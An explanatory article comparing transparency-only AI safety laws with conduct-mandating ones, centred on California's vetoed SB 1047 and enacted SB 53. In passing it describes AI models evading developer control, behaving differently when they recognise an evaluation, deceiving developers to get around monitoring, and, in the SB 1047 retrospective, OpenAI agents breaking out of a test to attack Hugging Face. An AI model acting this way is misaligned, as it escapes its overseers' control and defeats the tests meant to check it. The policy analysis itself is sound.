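# Transparency-only AI safety laws compared with laws that mandate safety conduct

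## What transparency duties and conduct duties require

Transparency-only AI safety laws require the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and then to do what they have published. Each company decides how much to promise. Under laws and bills that mandate safety conduct, the legislature or a regulator sets the standard, and companies must meet it regardless of what they have promised. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois, Congress and the European Union have worked with both approaches, often in the same text.

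### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

Laws usually call such a company a frontier developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) places its products within a wider class called foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take huge amounts of data and computing power to train and can then be used in many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators tend to count computation instead. SB 53 (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only if a developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

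These laws target catastrophic risks rather than everyday failures such as a wrong answer or a biased hiring tool. California defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

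A safety framework is a developer's own document on how it will find and limit such risks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most use if-then commitments, in which the developer names a dangerous capability, tests new models for it, and ties a response to the result. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time if a model can meaningfully help a novice make and use a weapon of mass destruction. The responses differ considerably between companies. Under the 2025 version of its framework, Meta would withhold a model at the "high" tier and stop developing it at the "critical" one, while xAI set its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks and promised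 heightened safeguards for high-risk scenarios.

Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The signatories without one included Mistral and Zhipu, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list maintained by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In July 2026, the panel of outside experts behind the Future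 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still had no framework to grade from Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Both companies had missed the deadline they agreed to, but the commitments set no penalty and gave nobody a way to enforce them.

### Disclosure, adherence and conduct

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report specified information. An adherence duty requires it to do what its own published framework commits it to. California's SB 53 imposes both in one sentence, under which a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The word "publish" creates the disclosure duty, and "comply with" creates the adherence duty. A law that imposes only these two duties, without specifying how protective the framework must be, is a transparency-only law. Committee analysts at the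 California Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch".

The case for requiring only transparency starts from how little outsiders know about AI developers. Bommasani and colleagues, writing at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, found the industry opaque in key areas and argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information, the law protects employees and outside evaluators who can check it, and later policy draws on the evidence. An adherence duty adds a legal reason to keep promises that used to be voluntary, but it binds the developer only to the current text, which the developer can change. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers rewrite their frameworks, starts from the premise that nobody can hold a company to a standard it can revise unnoticed. Legislators can require a company to announce and justify revisions, as California does, but the company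 can still lawfully weaken its promises if it meets those requirements.

A conduct duty takes the standard out of the developer's hands. It comes in three forms.

The broadest conduct duty is a general standard of care. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Legislators more often write it as a duty of reasonable care, and a court then decides, usually after something has gone wrong, what a careful developer would have done in the circumstances. Because the standard changes with the field's practice, it does not become outdated, but developers also cannot be sure in advance what it requires.

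A law can also ban deployment above a stated risk. The Seoul signatories voluntarily promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below a threshold, but each signatory chose its own threshold. A law that copied this wording and let each company choose the threshold would impose only an adherence duty. The ban becomes a conduct duty when the law itself sets the threshold.

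A law can also prescribe a specific measure, such as a named test, an outside audit or a particular security control. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule that frontier systems "must be evaluated for dangerous model capabilities following the protocol" it specifies. Compliance with such a rule is easy to check, but tests can become less informative over time. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently, and that benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top. A statute that names a test may therefore go on requiring it long after it has stopped measuring anything useful.

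Schuett and colleagues describe the choice between broad principles and specific rules as a spectrum. Rules give certainty and cost less to enforce, but they date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles are more adaptable but create uncertainty and are expensive to enforce. They recommend starting with binding principles under close supervision and adding rules as regulators learn. Like defenders of transparency-only laws, they assume that developers understand the technology better than the state does. But they also assume, as those defenders do not, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that a regulator who could not write good detailed rules can still judge whether a company's practice is adequate. Doubt about that last assumption is a fair reason to prefer disclosure, but if it holds, it is odd to make a company show its plan to the state without giving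 the state the power to call the plan inadequate.

Most laws mix these forms, so it makes more sense to classify individual clauses than whole statutes. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them (a measure), to assess and mitigate systemic risks (a general standard) and to report serious incidents (a disclosure). Bills before the New York and Illinois legislatures in mid-2025 combined published safety protocols (a disclosure) with annual third-party audits (a measure). Much of the law on frontier AI requires a firm to plan for its own risks but lets it choose the measures, a form that scholars of other industries call management-based regulation.

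### A one-page framework

Suppose a developer publishes a single page promising to "consider" testing new models for dangerous capabilities before release. It then trains a more powerful model and releases it without testing it. Stelling and colleagues found similar phrases, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", in most of the twelve real frameworks they read, applied to steps as significant as pausing development.

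If the law requires only disclosure, this developer has complied because the page is on its website. If the law also lists topics the framework must cover, a page that deals only with testing would fall short, though one with a thin sentence on each topic might pass. If the law also requires a report with each new model, the company may have to admit that it assessed nothing. That admission could hurt its reputation with customers and the press, but it would not make the release unlawful.

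The adherence duty depends on how the company words its framework. If the framework commits the company only to consider testing, the company meets that commitment even if an executive raises testing at a meeting and decides against it. To win, the state would have to show that nobody considered testing, and the evidence for that is in the company's own files. If the framework had said "will test", the same release would have been a plain breach. Two companies can therefore both release a model without testing it, and only the one with the better framework breaks the law.

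Under a duty of reasonable care, the page hardly matters, because the court looks at the release. The state could argue that frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation before the developer chooses safeguards, and that this developer skipped a step its competitors treat as routine. The state would probably win. The company's best reply is that the field has no settled practice to fall short of. It could cite Stelling and colleagues, who scored the twelve frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and found a median score of 18%.

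If a law bans deployment above a stated level of risk, its clause on burden of proof decides most cases in which the company never assessed its model's risk. If the state has to prove that the risk exceeded the limit, the company is protected because nobody knows how dangerous the model is. If the company has to prove that the risk was below the limit, it is in breach from the day of release.

A violation is quickest to prove when the law prescribes a specific test. The state only has to show that the company did not run the test, not that anyone was harmed or that the company acted unreasonably. The weakness is that another company can run the test half-heartedly, pass, and release a model that is just as dangerous.

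### Why the least careful developer matters most

Most large developers would be embarrassed to publish that page, but this offers limited reassurance because the harm also reaches people who are not the developer's customers. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains that everyone benefits from a safe model while its developer alone pays for the safety work, so each company is tempted to rely on the others' care and all of them together spend too little. The Oxford Law Blogs (2025) add two pressures: a race between developers and the "judgment proof problem". The latter arises because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter harms larger than its assets. A careless company can also hurt careful ones, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises the prospect of an "AI Three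 Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, that devastates the whole sector.

In an invented example, four careful developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe and a fifth developer has a 10% chance, all independent of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 13.5%. A law that halves the risk from each of the four careful developers lowers this to 11.8%. A law that halves only the fifth developer's risk lowers it to 8.7%, which is less than the 10% that would remain if the other four were perfectly safe.

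Real developers seem to differ widely. Stelling and colleagues' scores run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, and the Future of Life Institute's panel gave grades from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Neither exercise measures danger directly. The first scores documents rather than practice, and the second relies on public material and a company survey, so a careful but secretive company would score poorly in both. A low grade also matters less if the company's models are weak, and the developer with the world's most powerful model may be the most worrying even if its grade is good.

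There is also some evidence that low standards spread between companies. Several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, with some citing their competitors. If careful companies base their conduct on what careless ones do, a law that doesn't change the careless companies' conduct may also allow standards to fall at the careful ones.

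Disclosure duties can change some companies' conduct through publicity. Stelling and colleagues note that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when recruitment or relations with regulators are at stake. A disclosure duty therefore puts much more pressure on companies with a reputation for caution than on those that never claimed to be cautious. Conduct duties are limited by the jurisdiction of the state that imposes them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warned that AI companies can generally relocate with ease, and that national rules might set off competition between regulators instead of improving companies' behaviour.

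How any of these laws would treat the company with the one-page framework depends on whether a developer may lawfully promise little and what penalty it faces for breaking a promise. A heavy penalty for broken promises does little if the company was free to promise almost nothing, and it gives more careful companies a reason to trim their own frameworks. A demanding standard also does little if the penalty for breaching it is small.

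## California's SB 1047: a duty of reasonable care, vetoed in 2024

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed conduct duties on frontier developers, a year before it passed a bill based on transparency. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. SB 1047 passed its final vote on 29 August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. No court applied it, so its text is the only guide to how it would have worked.

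### Who had to do what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed duties on anyone who trained a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. The duties would also have applied to a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending over $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have lowered the dollar amounts.

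The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with limited human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

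Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol (the bill's term for a safety framework). The developer also had to publish the protocol, with limited redactions, and ensure that staff implemented it "as written". A transparency-only law could contain both of these duties. But SB 1047 also required the developer to take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the protocol contained.

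Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation. New York legislators later put a similar ban in their own bill.

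From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with these requirements, and to publish a redacted version of the audit report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement to the Attorney General assessing the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent a critical harm even if everyone followed it.

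### A weak protocol in court

The company with the one-page framework would have broken this law before it trained anything, because its promise to consider testing meets none of three requirements in the bill. The bill required a protocol whose protections, if they worked, would satisfy the duty of reasonable care. It also required a testing procedure and commitments specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had kept them.

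Suppose the company trains and releases its model anyway, and the Attorney General sues. In deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care, the court would have had to weigh four considerations, which the bill called "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- whether the protocol and its implementation were "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models
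- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk of critical harm

The final text of SB 1047 would therefore have had courts consider what a developer's protocol contained and how it compared with competitors' protocols. A developer that promised little and kept its word would have done well on faithfulness but poorly on the other three factors. One that missed part of an ambitious protocol would have done worse on faithfulness, but could still have pointed to the rest. If the law required only that developers follow their own protocols, only the second developer would be in trouble. SB 1047 would still have given developers a reason to promise less, because a broken promise counted against them, but a thin protocol would have counted against them too.

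Comparing a developer's protocol with its competitors' would have had limits. If every developer had cut back its protocol, they would all have looked "comparable", and the court would have had to rely on its own view of quality. A developer far ahead of the field might have had no real peers. But the duty to publish would have given the Attorney General the competitors' protocols needed for the comparison.

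The four considerations rested on the ordinary legal idea of reasonable care, which American lawyers often explain as a comparison of costs. A precaution is due if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in the chance of that harm. For example, if a hypothetical $2 million test would lower the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point, it is worth $5 million in avoided losses, and skipping it is careless. If it would lower the chance by only a tenth of a point, it is worth $500,000, and a reasonable company might skip it. Much of the argument over SB 1047 is about whether anyone could tell these two cases apart.

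### Before and after harm

The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over any violation and seek an injunction before anyone was hurt. A court could have ordered a developer to adopt a proper protocol or stop an unlawful release. But the state would not have approved models in advance, and the first compliance statement would have been due up to 30 days after release, so an early suit would have depended on the published protocol, a whistleblower or an incident report.

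Civil penalties were harder to get, because they required a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million, which are small compared with the $500 million of damage in the definition of critical harm. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. If a company had arranged its affiliates to avoid liability, the court could have held them all responsible for the full sum, which would have slightly eased the judgment-proof problem.

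A developer that broke its own protocol without hurting or imminently threatening anyone would thus have faced a court order and legal costs, but no civil penalty. SB 1047 was surprisingly lenient about such violations, though it was much stricter than a transparency-only law about what a developer could promise in its protocol.

### What the August amendments took out

Earlier drafts went further than the final bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, which analyzes a spring 2024 version, describes a Frontier Model Division within the state's technology department. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and issued safety standards. The August amendments, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates to the 19th and 22nd, removed the division but left a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve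 rules and guidance from the Government Operations Agency.

The amendments also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care, so a developer would answer only for its efforts instead of vouching for the result. They also cut back the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers no longer had to "prove" anything or prevent every harm.

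Removing the division also left the bill without the kind of specialist regulator that Schuett and colleagues thought broad principles needed. Under the final text, a generalist judge would have decided what reasonable care meant, with help from auditors and annual guidance from the agency. The agency would have had until January 2027 to begin issuing that guidance.

### Newsom's reasons

The bill split the industry and the Democratic Party. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* reports that 165 companies and organizations registered opposition. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024), the opponents included OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk called the bill necessary, and Anthropic told Newsom that its benefits "likely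 outweigh its costs".

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for the veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Third, it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

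Newsom did not argue against conduct duties in general. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable", and that California could not wait for a catastrophe. His message does not discuss reasonable care, audits or the shutdown capability. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi found the veto hard to reconcile with these statements because, in his view, the bill mainly made developers adopt safety protocols and follow them. This is a fair criticism of the message, though it understates the bill, which would also have let a court find the chosen protocol inadequate. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

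### Objections to any duty of care

The most serious objection to a conduct duty is that nobody yet knows what safe development consists of, so the law has no settled standard to enforce. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that critics thought the evidence was too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. Zoe Lofgren, then a senior Democrat on science policy in Congress, said that any framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data". On the critics' view, a court in the invented example might be unable to tell whether a test lowered the risk by one percentage point or a tenth of one.

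The committee answered with a passage from the first *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that a sudden leap in capabilities could leave people who waited for better evidence with no time to act. The passage shows that waiting is risky, but it does not provide the missing standard.

More practically, the bill's supporters answered that developers had already supplied a standard. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047 noted that the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Under the bill, developers had to consider industry best practices, and a court could compare their protocols. A judge can see that a company skipped a test its competitors run, even without knowing exactly how much that test reduces the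 risk.

This answer works well when a few developers lag behind the rest, but poorly when the whole field does too little. If the typical framework is as weak as Stelling and colleagues found, matching it proves little. Still, the least careful developer can account for most of the risk, so a standard that only brings laggards up to the common level would be worth having. The objection is much stronger against a law that sets detailed technical requirements than against one that requires reasonable care.

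Critics also called the liability vague, because a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and learn only in court that its precautions fell short. Supporters replied that reasonable care is the common law's default standard and that people already owe damages for foreseeable harm they carelessly cause. Supporters were right about existing law, but the standard would have been harder to apply under SB 1047. Courts usually apply it after an accident, when they can study what went wrong. Under the bill, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to decide before any accident, about a kind of harm with no precedent. The agency's guidance would have reduced this uncertainty over time without removing it, whereas a transparency-only law avoids it.

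Others oppose any regulation of how companies build AI. *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills*, an article on California's 2025 legislation, quotes a critic who wanted lawmakers to target harmful uses through consumer protection laws instead. That approach is reasonable for most products but fits catastrophic risk poorly, because a person who plans a mass killing is already willing to break the law, and a penalty afterward cannot undo the harm. Only the developer can test the model before anyone else has access to it. The critic was objecting to a set of laws that included SB 53, so anyone who accepts the objection has a reason to oppose transparency duties too.

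### Objections to this bill

Newsom's complaint about the threshold concerned SB 1047's design and was partly right. The agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train until the legislature amended it. The obvious remedy is to cover more models, but few of the bill's opponents would have welcomed that. Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold.

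Newsom's point about use is weaker. The bill would have covered a large model that someone used only to draft emails, but its duties concerned only critical harm, and a model's everyday use is a poor guide to how much it could help someone planning a biological attack. The bill would have allowed the release of a model that posed no unreasonable risk of such harm, though its developer would still have had to pay for the protocol and the audits.

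Developers of open models worried that the shutdown duty would make their releases impossible. These companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and alter the model, and they cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The bill limits the duty to models and copies that the developer controls, and the Assembly's analysts said that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch.

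That reply answers the objection about shutdowns but not the one about the release ban. The protocol had to describe how the developer tested for later modifications, which the bill defined to include the removal of safeguards. A risky model might therefore have satisfied the law if the company kept it behind its own monitoring, but not if the company published its weights. For the most dangerous models, the bill would have restricted open releases more than closed ones. Supporters considered this a benefit because a developer cannot recall published weights. It would have been a drawback for researchers who depend on open models, although the $100 million threshold excluded most of those models.

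*My takes on SB 1047*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains the claim that a developer could be liable for supplying public information that an ordinary person would not know. A reply there pointed out that the bill's exemption depends on what an ordinary person could access, which is far more than such a person knows. The bill's text supports the reply, since it exempts information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources.

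OpenAI and Lofgren wanted national rules rather than state ones. This objection is to a state making the law, so it would apply equally to a state transparency law. Newsom did not share it and wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress failed to act.

### Wiener's case two years later

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, and state officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Pho (2026), in the Mission Local article *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, asked the people who had fought over SB 1047 what they now thought. Wiener said his critics had been wrong and the vetoed bill would have covered the attack through several "pathways". Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI said the bill would have let the state begin work on mandatory audits. Newsom's office replied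 that he had signed SB 53 and that legislators had designed it to be updated. Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

Wiener's argument is strongest on reporting. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or in which important controls failed, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that last condition, but SB 1047's definition fits the attack better than SB 53's does. The release ban would have been harder to enforce, because it did not cover training or "reasonable evaluation", and the agents were in a test. The state would have had to argue that the evaluation was unreasonable, or that OpenAI had neglected the precautions the bill required from the start of training. We can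 only guess whether an audit would have prevented the attack.

Newsom has since moved towards the bill he vetoed. In September he asked state agencies how to require shutdown capabilities and outside evaluators, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced their recommendations in November. Under these, the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards. The recommendations go beyond SB 1047 in some respects. For example, state officials could order an emergency shutdown themselves. The state would also license auditors and could revoke their licences, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

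Wiener won Pelosi's seat in Congress that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026), so he will not be in Sacramento to vote on them. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that by early December four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations, but the legislature had not passed any of them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to write "robust standards" and "real shutdown authority" into law.

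## California's SB 53: publish a framework and follow it

Nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the experts he had asked for advice published the California Report. In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, to carry out some of their recommendations. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Wiener left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and the safety duties that began before training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He also dropped the duty of reasonable care and the ban on risky releases.

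### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sorts developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold. Computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts too, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Only large frontier developers, those that also exceed the revenue threshold, need a safety framework.

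A well-funded start-up could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and not have to publish a framework, because it has not yet sold much. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised this objection while the bill was pending. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek and a passage in the California Report that warns against thresholds based on developer size. These groups wanted a lighter law overall, but they were right on this point. A model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales, and a newcomer may well be less careful than an established company. Legislators were trying to spare small companies the paperwork, and in September they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

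From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### What a framework has to contain

The statute lists ten topics. For each one, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it.

| Topic the framework must cover | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practice | Which of them to adopt |
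| Capability thresholds that signal a possible catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie and how to test for them |
| Safeguards that follow from the test results | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| Review of results and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Whether a bad result stops the release |
| Outside assessors | Whether to use any, and for what |
| Updates to the framework | What triggers an update |
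| Security of unreleased model weights | Which attackers to defend against |
| Critical safety incidents | How to detect them and respond |
| Internal governance | Who is responsible for carrying out the framework |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight | How to assess and limit them |

The July draft was stricter. It required developers to provide a description "in specific detail" and to state what they would do once a model reached each threshold. The final text contains neither requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk.

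SB 53 constrains a framework's contents only through a list of topics it must cover and a ban on false statements. The rest of the law governs when a company publishes, to whom it reports and what happens if it fails to follow its framework. The law sets no minimum threshold, specifies no test and requires no safeguard. A developer could set its biological weapons threshold at a level no model will reach for years and still comply. The legislature seems to have known this. The law's opening findings state that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but the law imposes no duty to take such care.

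*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that a company could lawfully announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks. That is nearly right, but the law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a company can owe a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document". The Attorney General could argue that a page announcing that the company has no protocols is not a framework. If a court agreed, the company would have to write down some protocol for managing, assessing and mitigating risk, though it could be a weak one.

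### Following the framework, and changing it

The July draft required a large developer to "implement" its framework. Between July and September, legislators made this duty more explicit by adding "comply with", but they also removed the audits that would have checked compliance, which made the duty harder to enforce.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The law does not define "material", set any test for the justification or require anyone's approval. It also does not bar the developer from weakening the framework, and several developers have since avoided breaking their promises by doing so.

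The 30-day deadline for publishing changes also leaves a gap. Suppose a company drops a promised test on 1 March, releases a model without it on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The company has met the deadline, but the statute does not settle whether the old or new framework bound it on 2 March, and so whether it broke its promise. The Attorney General would have the better argument that the old one still applied, because the law ties the duty to comply to a published framework and only the old one was public on 2 March. The statute could have avoided this doubt by saying that a change takes effect when the company publishes it.

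### Reports to the public and to the state

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report is little more than a product description, covering the release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company.

Large developers must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took to follow the framework. The July version of the bill would also have required them to explain why they decided to release the model, how they reached that decision and what their assessments might have missed. Under the final version, outsiders can learn what a company found, but it is much harder to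 learn why the company considered the findings acceptable.

Developers may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, so SB 53 requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The July draft would have made these assessments public, but the final law keeps them confidential and exempts them from public records requests. The word "any" is also a weakness, because developers can avoid reporting by not assessing the risk.

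Frontier developers of both sizes must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
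- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen without injury or damage. The July version counted the theft of a model's weights even if it harmed nobody, and a model's first crossing of one of the company's own danger thresholds, but legislators removed both. Officials may therefore never hear of a near miss, even though they would want to study near misses before the first catastrophe. State officials later concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the definition.

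Members of the public can report incidents too. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, with the details anonymised and aggregated.

### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban covers any statement, so a chief executive's interview or a company blog post could break the law, as could the framework itself.

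The statute makes an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a company's safety team tested a model honestly and competently but missed a danger that nobody else had spotted, the exception protects the company for having called the model low-risk. It would not protect the company if an executive sincerely believed the model was low-risk but never asked whether anyone had run the tests. This is the closest the statute comes to a standard of care, though it applies only to what a company says about its model, not to the model's release.

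A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies. SB 53 doesn't include this provision, so the state would have to sue or use its general investigative powers to get them.

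The law relies heavily on employees because most evidence of a broken promise is inside the company. A developer may not stop a "covered employee" from reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The section protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities or a colleague with power to act on them, but does not mention journalists. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

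The duty to follow the published framework also strengthens whistleblower protections. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reported it might not be protected. Under SB 53, such a release breaks the law. California's general whistleblower statute already protects employees who report violations of law, so staff outside the safety team are also protected if they report it. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill in September, which matters because developers often hire outsiders to look for weaknesses by attacking their models.

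### What a violation costs

A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its framework. The amount depends on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so one that conceals an incident breaks the law but owes no civil penalty under it.

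The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A hypothetical company has promised to run a test that would cost it $5 million in staff time and delay. If it skips the test and the state has an even chance of finding out and winning in court, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $500,000, so skipping the test saves the company at least $4.5 million on average. Bad publicity might still deter it. The statute also does not define what counts as one violation, so a court could impose a larger total penalty by counting each untested model separately.

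The committee listed a cut in the maximum penalty, from $10 million to $1 million, among the September concessions. Under the July text, the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe and had done so before. A first violation of that kind carried a maximum of $1 million, while an unknowing and harmless one carried a maximum of $10,000, with 30 days to correct it. The amendment therefore lowered the maximum only for the worst repeat offenders and raised it for clerical mistakes. Business groups complained that a "possible paperwork error" could cost $1 million, with no chance to correct it first. The text does allow this, but a court that must consider severity is unlikely to fine anyone that much for a late form.

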